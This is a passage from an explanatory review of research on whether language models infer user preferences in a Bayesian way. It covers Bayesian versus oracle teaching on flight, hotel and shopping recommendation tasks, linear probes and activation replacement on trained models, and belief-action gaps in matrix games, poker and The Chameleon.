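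The researchers made two versions of the dialogues. In oracle teaching, the assistant knows the user's reward function and always recommends the user's favourite flight. In Bayesian teaching, the Bayesian Assistant makes the recommendations. It has seen only the user's earlier choices, so it often picks the wrong flight, especially in the early rounds, and the user corrects it.

The table shows direct accuracy in per cent after the first and fifth rounds.

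| Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

After one round, the models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's picks were within 3 percentage points of its 58% accuracy. After five rounds, they trailed its 81% accuracy by 5 to 13 points. They had therefore learned to use a single user's choice almost as well as the program, but were worse at combining several choices.

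Training took about an hour per model on four high-end processors. Two variations of the training also worked on Gemma, though less well. Direct preference optimisation, which here trained the model to rank the Bayesian Assistant's pick above a random alternative, reached 66%. Updating only a small set of added weights, which needs fewer computing resources, reached 70%.

The training dialogues covered all 624 reward functions, so this test used new flights but no new kinds of user. The models still had to work out which user they were facing. Bayesian-trained models made the same choice as the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time. Tsvilodub and colleagues retested the trained Gemma models and found 84% agreement after Bayesian teaching and 69% after oracle teaching.

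### Why guesses taught more than answers

Training a model on the Bayesian program's best guesses works better than training it on correct answers, even though the guesses are often wrong. Van Steenkiste and Linzen say they expected the guesses to teach the model to stay uncertain and to update, which correct answers might not do.

The two-feature example from earlier shows how the two kinds of training data differ. In turn 1, the user took a short, expensive flight over a long, cheap one. Suppose the next two flights have the same duration but prices of 0.2 and 0.6. Under the posterior after turn 1, the user has a 75% chance of preferring the more expensive flight. If 100 training dialogues began this way, the oracle would recommend the expensive flight in about 75 of them and the cheap one in about 25, with nothing in the text to distinguish the two groups. The Bayesian Assistant would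 recommend the expensive flight in all 100. Its picks follow a rule the model can learn, because they depend only on information the model also has.

With unlimited data, training on the oracle's answers should work too, because next-word prediction pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data, here 75% and 25%. A model that always gives its most likely answer would then recommend the expensive flight. If so, Bayesian teaching works better because its examples are less noisy, so a model needs fewer of them. However, Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they trained on more examples, so a shortage of data may not be the whole explanation.

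The dialogues also differ in their feedback. An oracle is never wrong, so its dialogues contain no corrections, and a model trained on them first receives one during the test.

The researchers tested whether mistakes of any kind would help, perhaps by keeping the model from memorising its training data. They trained Gemma on oracle dialogues in which the assistant recommended a random wrong flight 40% of the time, roughly the Bayesian Assistant's error rate over five rounds. This version reached only 45%, and its results varied a lot between training runs. The Bayesian Assistant's mistakes must therefore be useful because they are reasonable given the evidence.

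The control does not show that the benefit comes from learning to be uncertain, because random errors also weaken the oracle's signal, and that alone would make a model do worse. If a flight has probability p of being the favourite, the assistant in these dialogues recommends it with probability 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.4p. The ranking of the flights stays the same, but the differences between their probabilities shrink to 40% of their original size.

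The Bayesian Assistant starts from the right prior, with every user equally likely, but this explains only part of why it teaches well. The researchers also trained Gemma on two versions of the program with different priors. Gemma reached 71% when the program started from untrained Gemma's own stated prior, and 66% when it started from the opposite of that prior. Both results were better than the 61% Gemma reached when trained on the oracle.

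Bayesian teaching also stopped Gemma's accuracy from dropping for users whose preferences were far from its prior. Accuracy had fallen by about 10 points per unit of distance from the prior, but after the training it rose by 1.5 points per unit.

### What happened to the stated beliefs

The models had trained only on picks, so any improvement in their answers to the 1-to-5 questions was a side effect. The table gives final-round results in per cent. All beliefs are token-scored, and the last column is the same baseline as in the earlier table.

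| Model and teaching | Direct accuracy | Belief-based accuracy | Agreement | Agreement if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, oracle | 61 | 64 | 76 | 46 |
| Gemma, Bayesian | 76 | 72 | 81 | 58 |
| Llama, oracle | 62 | 66 | 77 | 47 |
| Llama, Bayesian | 75 | 72 | 81 | 58 |
| Qwen, oracle | 53 | 36 | 36 | 34 |
| Qwen, Bayesian | 68 | 36 | 35 | 35 |

The side effect was large for Gemma and Llama. Bayesian teaching raised belief-based accuracy from 48% for Gemma and 47% for Llama to 72% for both. Agreement between the stated beliefs and the picks rose from 46% for Gemma and 32% for Llama to 81% for both. If asked about the user's preferences, either trained model would give a useful answer that was usually consistent with its recommendation.

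Qiu and colleagues note that agreement between beliefs and picks was highest after Bayesian teaching. Higher accuracy accounts for this, because two accurate predictions often match just because both are right. Both kinds of teaching closed about 55% of the gap between the last column and perfect agreement. Bayesian teaching made the beliefs and picks more accurate, but no more consistent with each other than oracle teaching did.

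Bayesian teaching raised the accuracy of Qwen's picks by 31 points, but its belief-based accuracy stayed near chance at 36%. Its picks and stated beliefs agreed exactly as often as unrelated predictions would. Qwen must have learned something about the user, but its answers to the 1-to-5 questions did not reflect it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these answers may draw on the same internal representation as the picks in Gemma and Llama, but not in Qwen. A poor stated distribution therefore does not prove that a model has failed to learn a user's preferences.

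A model's actions can also come to agree more with its stated beliefs without those beliefs improving. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on hidden-object puzzles using rewards for well-timed actions. The agents became much less likely to answer while their own notes still listed several possibilities, but the notes did not become consistently more exact.

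### Training on the preferences themselves

The researchers also trained Gemma to answer the preference questions. After each round, they used the levels in the Bayesian Assistant's most probable reward function as the correct answers, such as "1" for price. They compared this with training on picks and training on both picks and answers.

| What Gemma 2 9B trained on | Direct accuracy (%) | Belief-based accuracy (%) |
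|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37 | 48 |
| The program's picks | 76 | 72 |
| The program's preference estimates | 55 | 79 |
| Both | 78 | 79 |

Training on picks greatly improved the stated preferences, much more than training on preferences improved the picks. To pick a flight well, a model must infer the user's preferences and then apply them, while stating the preferences requires only inferring them. Untrained Gemma could not apply preferences reliably, even with the exact posterior in the conversation. The preference-trained model seems to have kept part of this weakness, since an external program using its beliefs could reach 79%, while its own picks reached 55%.

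Even this training did not show the model a distribution, because each target gave a single level for each feature, although the program had a probability for each of the five. With an even prior and a yes-or-no likelihood, every reward function that fits all the choices has the same probability, so several usually tie for most probable. If the training program breaks ties at random, each target is a random draw from the exact posterior, and a model that sees enough of them will learn the right probabilities. If it always takes the first reward function on a list, the model will learn to favour whichever levels come first. Belief-based accuracy would barely differ between the two cases.

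### When one choice reveals a lot

The information gain test measures the distributions more directly. An average gain of 1.2 per round over five rounds would raise the probability of the user's true reward function from 1 in 624 to about 65%.

Both trained versions of Gemma made better recommendations when the user's choices were more informative, but only up to a point. The oracle-trained model stopped improving earlier, and the Bayesian-trained model ended with higher accuracy. The researchers then calculated the information gain from each model's stated distributions. For weakly informative choices, it rose with the exact gain, more closely after Bayesian teaching than after oracle teaching. For highly informative choices, the relationship disappeared in both models, and their stated beliefs moved no further than they did after a moderately informative choice.

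The gains also differ in size. On the researchers' plot, the average gains from Gemma's distributions lie roughly between −0.4 and 0.3 per round, while the exact gains reach about 1.2. A negative gain means that the true reward function became less probable after the evidence. So a model can have a belief-based accuracy of 72% even when its probabilities are far from the exact posterior.

Part of this shortfall may come from the measurement, which multiplies separate distributions and so ignores any correlation between preferences. In the two-feature example, the exact probability after turn 2 that the user strongly dislikes both high prices and long flights is 16.7%, but multiplying the correct separate probabilities gives 11.1%. So even a model that answered perfectly on every scale would show too small a gain for that user.

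van Steenkiste and Linzen write that the results suggest models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". The research paper is more cautious and concludes from this test that even the Bayesian-trained Gemma only approximates the Bayesian strategy. The levelling-off supports the cautious reading.

### From flights to hotels and shopping

Qiu and colleagues next tested whether the training helped beyond flights with four features. They varied the number from two to eight, adding details such as layover time and checked bags. The trained models kept most of their advantage, and their accuracy relative to the Bayesian Assistant fell only moderately as features were added.

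The researchers also tested the models on two other tasks without further training. In the hotel task, each hotel had a distance from the city centre, a price, a rating and amenities. The shopping task used real product listings in 100 categories, with simulated users who wanted things like a machine-washable shirt or gluten-free food. The shopping task had no Bayesian Assistant because it is hard to list every possible shopper, so the researchers compared the models with versions trained directly on shopping dialogues. The table gives final-round direct accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the Bayesian Assistant for hotels and the directly trained model for shopping.

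| Task and model | Untrained | Oracle, flights | Bayesian, flights | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37 | 53 | 66 | 81 |
| Hotels, Llama | 41 | 56 | 65 | 81 |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36 | 48 | 59 | 81 |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| Shopping, Llama | 59 | 63 | 70 | 82 |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43 | 66 | 69 | 81 |

The shopping result is the stronger evidence of a general skill, because the products have long descriptions and the users' goals do not fit the flight scales. Bayesian teaching had a smaller advantage over oracle teaching in shopping, and for Qwen the 3-point difference was not statistically significant. Untrained Gemma and Llama did better at shopping than at flights, gaining 8 and 9 points between the first and last rounds, compared with 14 and 13 for the Bayesian-trained versions.

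In every task, the assistant picks one of three options and then learns the user's choice. Some of the improvement could come from learning this format. The shopping test also measured only the assistant's picks, so it does not show whether the trained models could state a shopper's preferences.

### Real travellers

To test the models on people, the researchers recruited 500 participants to play the user. Each participant rated their own preferences on the four scales, then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. The researchers told them to follow their ratings and required them to think for at least 30 seconds before choosing.

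The untrained models did well with these travellers from the beginning but did not improve over the rounds. Most participants said they preferred cheaper flights, so a model could do well by assuming typical tastes, without learning about the particular traveller. The researchers checked this by testing untrained Gemma on simulated users whose reward functions matched ones that participants had stated. It scored about 60%, compared with 37% across all simulated users.

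The trained models improved as they saw more choices, and Bayesian teaching again beat oracle teaching. But every assistant, including the Bayesian Assistant, was much less accurate with the travellers than with simulated users. This was mainly because the travellers' choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

Even an assistant that knew a traveller's stated ratings with certainty would predict only 60% of the traveller's choices if it used the study's linear rule. Better updating would not raise that figure, because the error arises in predicting choices from the ratings.

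Even careful people could produce this mismatch. Someone who rates price and duration the same may still care more about price, if five levels are too coarse to record the difference. People may also weigh features in ways that a simple sum does not capture, such as refusing any flight that leaves after 9 PM. A model trained directly on choices could learn such habits and beat 60%, but its distribution would describe how the person chooses, which can differ from what they would say they prefer.

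About 40% of the participants matched their ratings in at least four of the five rounds. If every participant had an independent 60% chance of matching in each round, about 34% would have done so, which suggests that some people were somewhat more consistent than others. All the models did better with the consistent group, and the Bayesian-trained Gemma's lead over the untrained version was larger with that group.

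In another test, the researchers still showed the models the travellers' real choices, but asked the models to predict what the travellers' ratings implied for 100 new sets of flights. Untrained Gemma was the best model at first but got worse as it saw more choices, and the Bayesian-trained Gemma finished ahead.

With real travellers, the Bayesian-trained models also beat the Bayesian Assistant whose guesses they were trained on. The same pattern appeared in simulations in which the user sometimes chose a flight other than their favourite. The Bayesian Assistant was best when users made no errors, but the Bayesian-trained Gemma was more accurate at error rates between 10% and 60%.

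Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that language models can be more robust than symbolic programs, but the program they used for comparison is unusually fragile. Its likelihood is yes-or-no, so one mistaken choice permanently rules out the true reward function. At a 10% error rate, about 41% of five-round dialogues contain at least one mistake. A program with the softer likelihood described earlier would be a fairer comparison.

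### Training the distribution itself

Qiu and colleagues used picks or single preference levels as training targets. Two papers from November 2026 instead train models on a fuller account of their beliefs.

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy both the actions and the written beliefs of a Bayesian program. In their film task, a simulated user has hidden weights on eight film attributes. The assistant asks the user to compare up to 10 pairs of films, then recommends one of 40 others. At each turn the trained model first writes the program's average estimate of every weight. Before recommending, it also writes a score for each film.

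The score is the recommended film's position in the user's own ranking, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. Llama improved from 0.496, about what random picks would give, to 0.100, and the program scored 0.071. Versions trained only on the program's actions asked useful questions but often failed to turn the answers into a good recommendation. Writing out the intermediate belief therefore mattered more here than in the flight task, where Gemma did well after training on picks alone. Recommending from 40 films with eight attributes takes more calculation than choosing one of three flights.

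The written belief contains only averages, so it does not show how sure the model is about each weight. The skill also did not carry over when Li, Chang and Garcia tested a model on a type of task left out of its training. Their tasks, which included decoding hidden circuits and guessing words, differ much more than flights and hotels do.

In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) train the probabilities directly, for a population rather than a single user. Suppose a model predicts that viewers of a painting are equally likely to choose "contentment" or "sadness". Half the viewers may see a peaceful night and feel content while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad, or every viewer may be torn between the two. The prediction is the same in both cases, but finding out which kind of viewer is answering would improve it only in the first.

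Belief-Grouped Policy Optimization has the model list up to four beliefs people might hold. For each belief, the model estimates what share of people hold it and which groups they tend to belong to. It then writes the percentage chance that someone with that belief would give each possible answer. Adding up these percentages, weighted by the shares, gives the prediction for the whole population.

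During training, the method compares the predictions with people's real answers. Nobody records which belief led to an answer, so the method uses Bayes' rule to divide the credit. Suppose the two beliefs about the painting are equally common, and the model predicts "sadness" from 10% of the people who see a peaceful night and 90% of those who think of home. If a person answers "sadness", the second belief receives

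(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

of the credit, and the first receives 10%. The full calculation also uses the person's group, such as their political party.

Each prediction then receives a log score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed answer, weighted by that credit. The average score is highest when the predicted probabilities match the true shares. If 70% of people choose "contentment", a prediction of 70% and 30% scores −0.61 on average, while a prediction of 99% and 1% scores −1.39. Rewarding the model for naming the right answer would instead encourage it to always name "contentment", which would be right 70% of the time, compared with 58% if it varied its answers in proportion to the true shares.

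The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, on opinion surveys, chatbot safety ratings, emotional reactions to art and ratings of photographs. They measured error with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and real distributions match and grows as they differ. On US opinion questions, training reduced the 4B model's average error within political groups from 0.070 to 0.024. This was 44% lower than the best competing method's 0.043, the new method's largest improvement. On the image tasks, the improvement was at most 12%. Training with a right-or-wrong reward instead raised the error on the US opinion questions to 0.190, because the model put too much probability on the most common answer.

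The researchers tested the method on simulated people who followed known rules, such as picking the red object, because the model's beliefs can't be checked against real surveys. The method separated the groups almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the Bayesian division of credit with one based only on each person's group label, the average error rose from 0.058 to 0.128.

The method needs real answers to find uncommon beliefs. In half of its training attempts, the model sees four people's answers before it writes the list, and the method tests that list on four other answers. Without this step, the error for the rarest group in the artificial test rose from 0.018 to 0.116. The full method generates up to about three times as much text in training as competing methods.

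An assistant could use such a list as a prior over types of user and update it with the same calculation after each choice. Li, Song and colleagues did not test this, since their model predicts from the question alone and never follows one person over several turns. There is also reason to check the list before relying on it, because for one painting of a ruined city, the trained model estimated that 37% of viewers held a belief that would lead most of them to choose "sadness", but none of the real viewers had chosen it.

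## What the model encodes compared with what it says

Anything Qwen 2.5 7B learned about users from Bayesian teaching but left out of its answers to the 1-to-5 questions must have been in its activations. Two recent studies look for beliefs in models' activations. One examines the trained flight models, and the other compares decoded beliefs with models' own reports in games with hidden information.

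### Reading a belief and replacing it

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers, 42 of them in Gemma 2 9B. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for the token. A linear probe converts one of these lists into a belief. For every level of the preference scale, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score for a level = (weight 1 × number 1) + (weight 2 × number 2) + … + a constant

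Taking the exponential of each of the five scores and dividing each result by the sum of all five results gives five probabilities. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on conversations for which they know the correct belief, and leave the language model unchanged. They prefer linear probes because a weighted sum can't do much inference of its own.

A probe can succeed even when the model has inferred nothing about the user. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, and took the probes' success as evidence that the model infers these traits. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the task with a classifier that used only the wording of the conversation and no language model. This classifier was more accurate than every probe Chen and colleagues had used to steer the model,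 and those probes were 91 to 96% accurate. The model may infer the traits, but the probes' accuracy doesn't establish that it does.

Researchers use activation replacement to test whether a model relies on the information that a probe can decode. They take activations from conversations that support one belief and write them into a conversation that supports another, without changing the text. If the model's recommendation changes to suit the new belief, the recommendation depends on something in the replaced activations.

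### The trained flight models

Tsvilodub and colleagues set four requirements for a model to count as a Bayesian decision maker. It must act like one, represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes, use those beliefs when it chooses, and compute its choice from them correctly. They tested the untrained, oracle-trained and Bayesian-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B from Qiu and colleagues' study against these requirements.

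The agreement rates given earlier, 84% after Bayesian teaching and 69% after oracle teaching, test the first requirement. The Bayesian-trained model's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-trained model. The evenness of its probabilities over the three flights also correlated more strongly with the assistant's uncertainty, at 0.61 compared with 0.30.

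For the second requirement, the researchers trained probes to predict the assistant's belief about each feature after four rounds, which it uses to make the fifth recommendation. The best probes had a KL divergence of 0.25 for the Bayesian-trained model and 0.40 for the oracle-trained one. Guessing 20% for every level would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, and probes on the untrained model scored close to that.

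A divergence of 0.25 is still a noticeable error. For example, if the exact belief is 66.7% for level 1 and 33.3% for level 2, the divergence would be 0.25 (using natural logarithms) for a decoded belief of 50% for level 1, 28% for level 2, and 22% for levels that the evidence has ruled out.

The untrained model serves as a control. It receives the same flights and choices, so if a probe could recover the user's preferences from traces of the text alone, it should have succeeded on the untrained model too. Fine-tuning must have added something that the probe detects.

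However, the models' choices did not differ most from the assistant's in the conversations with the worst decoded beliefs. This could mean that the models ignore the decoded belief, or that other errors hide its influence. Distinguishing between these explanations required an intervention.

### Replacing the belief

For each feature and direction, such as a preference for long flights, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from the 500 training conversations in which the assistant's belief in that preference was strongest. They then mixed this average in equal parts with a new conversation's activations across eight layers, starting at the user's fourth piece of feedback and continuing for the next 32 tokens.

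The Bayesian Assistant would change its recommendation under the new belief in 31 to 38% of the conversations. The score averages two rates: how often the model switched to the right flight when the assistant would switch, and how often it kept its recommendation when the assistant would keep its own. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 50%.

The Bayesian-trained Gemma scored 77% and the oracle-trained one 52%. Random numbers of the same overall size barely changed the recommendations, so the disturbance alone does not explain the result. The Bayesian-trained model usually failed by keeping its old recommendation, and when it switched, it chose the right flight about 84% of the time.

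The intervention worked best around layers 15 to 22 and had no useful effect in the upper layers. The probe could still read the belief in those upper layers, but the belief no longer affected the model's choice.

The researchers suggest that the oracle-trained model does not use its encoded beliefs. That may be too strong, because they chose the layers, the number of tokens and the strength of the blend to suit the Bayesian-trained model. When they swapped the averaged activations between models, beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model raised the oracle-trained model's score to 61%, and beliefs from the oracle-trained model lowered the Bayesian-trained model's score to 61%. So the two models seem to differ in both their beliefs and how they use them.

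A further experiment tested whether the model keeps a running posterior and revises it each round, or goes back over all the evidence when it makes a choice. The researchers blocked parts of the model's attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on earlier ones. When the Bayesian-trained model could use only the latest feedback at each step, its agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When it could use all the earlier rounds at the end but could not build up a result along the way, agreement fell to 68%. Going back over all the evidence therefore describes the model better, although neither account describes it fully. If the model does work this way, its "prior" for a round may not be stored anywhere between rounds.

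### Feeding decoded beliefs into an exact rule

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the fourth requirement by using the Bayesian Assistant's rule to choose a flight from the beliefs that the probe decoded. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each choice matched the assistant's. The figures for Llama's and Qwen's own picks come from subtracting the reported gains.

| Model and teaching | Model's own picks | Exact rule with decoded beliefs | Gain |
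|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Bayesian | 84 | 86 | 2 |
| Gemma, oracle | 69 | 78 | 9 |
| Llama, Bayesian | 83 | 86 | 3 |
| Llama, oracle | 72 | 82 | 10 |
| Qwen, Bayesian | 73 | 80 | 7 |
| Qwen, oracle | 68 | 74 | 6 |

With perfect beliefs, the exact rule would score 100%. The Bayesian-trained Gemma scores 16 points below that, and applying the exact rule to the beliefs that the probe can read recovers only 2 of them. The model therefore already makes nearly the best use of those beliefs, and the other 14 points reflect errors in the beliefs themselves. The oracle-trained Gemma scores 31 points below 100%, and the exact rule recovers 9 of them. Almost a third of its shortfall therefore comes from poor use of information it already encodes, and the other 22 points come from errors in its beliefs.

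This division depends on the probe. If the model encodes part of its belief in a way that a weighted sum can't read, some of the 14 points come from the probe's failure to read it. The contrast between the two kinds of teaching holds for Llama but not for Qwen, which gained about the same from each. In the replacement test, the Bayesian-trained Llama showed an effect, but the Bayesian-trained Qwen scored near chance.

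The study did not ask any model to state its beliefs in words, but Qiu and colleagues had already asked the same models for ratings. Picks based on the Bayesian-trained Qwen's decoded beliefs matched the assistant's picks 80% of the time, and the assistant picks the user's favourite flight 81% of the time. Given those two rates, picks based on the decoded beliefs would be the user's favourite at least 61% of the time. Picks based on the same model's token-scored answers were the favourite 36% of the time. Qwen's activations therefore contained a good deal of information about the user that the rating questions did not elicit.

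Untrained Gemma shows the opposite pattern. The probe recovered almost nothing from it, yet its answers to the rating questions gave an accuracy of 48%. This may be because the questions prompt the model to work out answers it had not already computed.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found that asking a model to rate its own state changes what a probe reads. They tracked four states, such as interest and focus, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They calculated the ratings from the probabilities of the digits, much as Qiu and colleagues did. Where a rating and its probe were clearly related, a probe reading from before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the rating, and one from after it explained 13.6%. A neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted the probe reading as much as a question about the state itself. The study measured mood-like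 states of the model, not beliefs about a user, so the effect sizes may not apply to such beliefs. But the result suggests that a decoded belief and a stated one can reflect different moments in the computation.

### Hidden strategies, cards and words

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) directly compares decoded beliefs with models' own reports. The models had to infer something about other players instead of a user's preferences, but the task has a similar structure, in which evidence about a hidden quantity arrives in steps and the model's choice should depend on both. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which are larger or newer than the flight models.

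In the repeated matrix games, two players each choose action A or B, and a payoff table gives the points for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from past rounds. In the poker variant, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet over up to three rounds. In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue about a secret word, but one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and has to bluff.

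The researchers trained probes to predict a hidden quantity from the activations at the last token before the model acts, and they also asked the model about that quantity in words. For the opponent's strategy and the game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone), the model wrote out probabilities. For the opponent's card, the secret word and the identity of the chameleon, they used token scoring.

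The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the models' own reports in four of these five comparisons, and some of the reports were barely better than always giving the most common answer. The model's own report was more accurate only for the secret word, which was also the only belief decoded without training on the correct answers. The researchers did not train an ordinary probe for it. They explain that secret words, unlike card values, have no order, and that predicting them directly would have needed a more complex probe. Instead, they measured how closely the activations lined up with the model's internal code for each word.

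### How much of the gap comes from the probe

A probe is trained on thousands of examples labeled with the correct answer, while the model gets a question and no examples. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) made this point about questions of fact in *Cognitive Dissonance*. Probes on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, were more accurate than the models' own answers, largely because the probes were better calibrated. But after GPT2-XL was also trained on correct answers, it beat its probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two sets of questions and lost by 1.7 on the third. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes outperformed open models' verbally stated confidence in all three subject areas, but those probes also had training examples that the models did not.

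The matrix games show how training can help a probe. Sobotka and colleagues drew each opponent's probability of playing A uniformly between 0 and 100%. If an opponent plays A in both of the first two rounds, the observed frequency is 100%, but the best estimate under that distribution is 75%. Using 75% instead reduces the average error from 25 to 16 percentage points. A probe can learn this adjustment from its training data. The prompt does not include how the researchers chose the opponents, so the model cannot determine that the adjustment is right.

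To check whether the probe was doing the inference itself, the researchers trained another linear predictor as a control, using the raw facts in the prompt, including the payoffs and past actions, without access to Llama's activations. This control did nearly as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy. It stayed near chance at predicting the equilibrium and at a related task of working out which of two known types the opponent was, while the probe did much better on both.

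A linear predictor can't calculate an equilibrium from a payoff table, however much training it gets, so for those two quantities the model must have transformed the raw facts into a more useful form.

Another test measured how quickly a probe learns. The probe predicts each batch of answers after training only on the earlier batches, and the better its predictions, the fewer bits are needed to record the answers. At the best layer, this reduced the number of bits by a factor of 1.85 for Llama, 1.82 for Qwen3 and 1.20 for gpt-oss, while the early layers gave no reduction. If the probes had been computing the answers themselves instead of reading them from the model, they should have done about as well on the early layers.

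Both controls support the claim that the models encode more than the raw text. However, the probe was fitted on training games, and neither control makes a similar adjustment to the model's stated probabilities. A fairer comparison would use the same games to fit the same kind of correction to the stated probabilities before scoring them. Until someone does this, the size of the gap between the probe and the stated probabilities is uncertain. The gap is least convincing for the opponent's strategy, where simple counting does almost as well as the probe.

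A probe's training can also distort the beliefs it decodes. When Tsvilodub and colleagues made one of the simulated user's choices random, the beliefs they decoded from the Bayesian-trained Gemma became far too certain, with a divergence of 0.52. Applying a single flattening adjustment to all of these beliefs reduced the divergence to 0.08. The researchers had trained the probes only on users who never made mistakes, and they suspect that the probes caused the excess certainty.

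### Measuring whether updates follow Bayes' rule

A belief can be inaccurate and still move correctly when new evidence arrives. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, introduced a measure of this, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It compares two quantities for any pair of hypotheses:

observed update = log(odds after the evidence) − log(odds before it)

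expected update = log(probability of the evidence under hypothesis 1 ÷ probability under hypothesis 2)

Bayes' rule makes the two equal. The coefficient is their correlation over many cases, so 1 means the updates are perfectly in proportion and 0 means they are unrelated.

In one of the matrix games, for example, the model is told that the opponent is either type 1, who plays A 28% of the time, or type 2, who plays A 63% of the time. If the opponent plays A, the expected update is log(0.28 ÷ 0.63) = −0.81, so a belief that started at 50% for type 1 should fall to 30.8%. A model that moved to 40% would have an observed update of −0.41, which is in the right direction but half the correct size.

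If every update were half the correct size, the correlation coefficient would still be 1. It therefore needs to be read together with the slope of the line relating observed to expected updates, which would be 0.5 in this case.

Imran and colleagues tested models from five families, none trained to follow instructions and the largest with about 15 billion parameters. Among the smaller and larger models listed for each family, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and rose with size. The slopes ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, so all of these models updated too little. Even the best of them updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

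Sobotka and colleagues calculated the coefficient after each round for both decoded beliefs and the models' own reports. In the early rounds, the decoded beliefs updated much more consistently than the reports, but both later became less consistent. The coefficient for decoded beliefs fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the poker variant and The Chameleon. Llama's slope in the matrix games began near 1 and later dropped below it, so the model went from updating by about the right amount to updating too little.

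Random errors in the probe can't easily explain this, because they would weaken the correlation but not flatten the slope on average. But a probe that systematically understates extreme beliefs could flatten it, since beliefs grow more extreme as evidence accumulates. The poker and Chameleon results also need more caution than those for the matrix games. In the matrix games, the prompt states how likely each type is to play A. In the other two, the researchers took the likelihoods from the language models that played the other parts.

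The position of the evidence may also matter. After 15 rounds of a matrix game, the researchers trained probes to recover each of the opponent's past actions from Llama's activations. The first and most recent actions were the easiest to recover, and the probes for the middle ones needed the most training. An exact updater would weight every round equally, because the opponent's strategy never changes.

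This is indirect evidence of bias, because an action that is easier to decode does not necessarily affect the belief more. The researchers report it only for Llama. In the flight task, reordering the first four rounds did not significantly change how often the trained models agreed with the Bayesian Assistant, but those conversations were much shorter and the models had been trained on the task.

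### Acting on the decoded belief

Sobotka and colleagues calculated the action with the highest expected payoff under each decoded belief to measure what the models lost by not acting on their beliefs. In about 95% of the matrix games, this action would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement.

The 95% figure counts any gain, however small, so a model that gave the best action a probability of 99% would still count as having lost something. Llama lost much more than that, covering only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play.

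The payoffs also made the belief about the opponent less important than it seems. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does. If opponents' strategies are spread evenly, a player who ignored the history and assumed that the opponent was equally likely to play A or B would achieve about 87% of the possible gain over random play. Playing this way would give Llama about 80% of its possible improvement.

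Most of Llama's loss therefore comes from failing to compare the payoffs, and a smaller part comes from not using what its activations encode about the opponent. Untrained Gemma had a similar weakness in the flight task, where it chose badly even when given the exact posterior.

Llama's choices also depended on the actions' labels. The model often gave the better action a probability above 90% when it was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B. The model still favored A when the researchers changed the order of the options. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but did not consistently improve their payoffs.

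In the matrix games, pushing the activations directly towards a different belief about the opponent moved the models' choices closer to the intended behaviour in around 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. For gpt-oss in the poker variant, the result was close to chance. So the decoded beliefs have only a weak influence on what the models do.

Models can also choose well when the probe finds no clear belief. In the hardest version of the matrix games, the model had to infer the opponent's type from two payoff tables. Decoded beliefs and the models' own reports were both poor, sometimes close to random. Llama still chose the best action against the true type 94% of the time, and Qwen3 86%. The researchers suggest that the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions without first identifying the type.

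### When the model can reason first

The models in the matrix games had to answer with a single letter. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* examined what changes when a model reasons before it acts. In the experiment, gpt-oss 20B had to collect a key and open a door in a small grid world. The study used the model's moves to estimate how much it valued each position. It then measured how much lower each move's expected value was than that of the best move under the decoded belief. This difference fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it.

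The probe decoded the agent's exact position correctly 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, so reasoning seems to have improved how the model used its information more than the information itself. But the 0.467 figure depends on a weak estimate of what the model was trying to achieve. Before reasoning, the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of unseen moves, while guessing among four directions would get 25%.

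Sobotka and colleagues also tested three commercial models released between August 2025 and March 2026. They could not read the models' activations, so these results cover only stated beliefs and choices. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, reported much more accurate beliefs in almost every test, and they mostly lost the bias towards one letter. Claude's reasoning often included an explicit estimate of the opponent's strategy.

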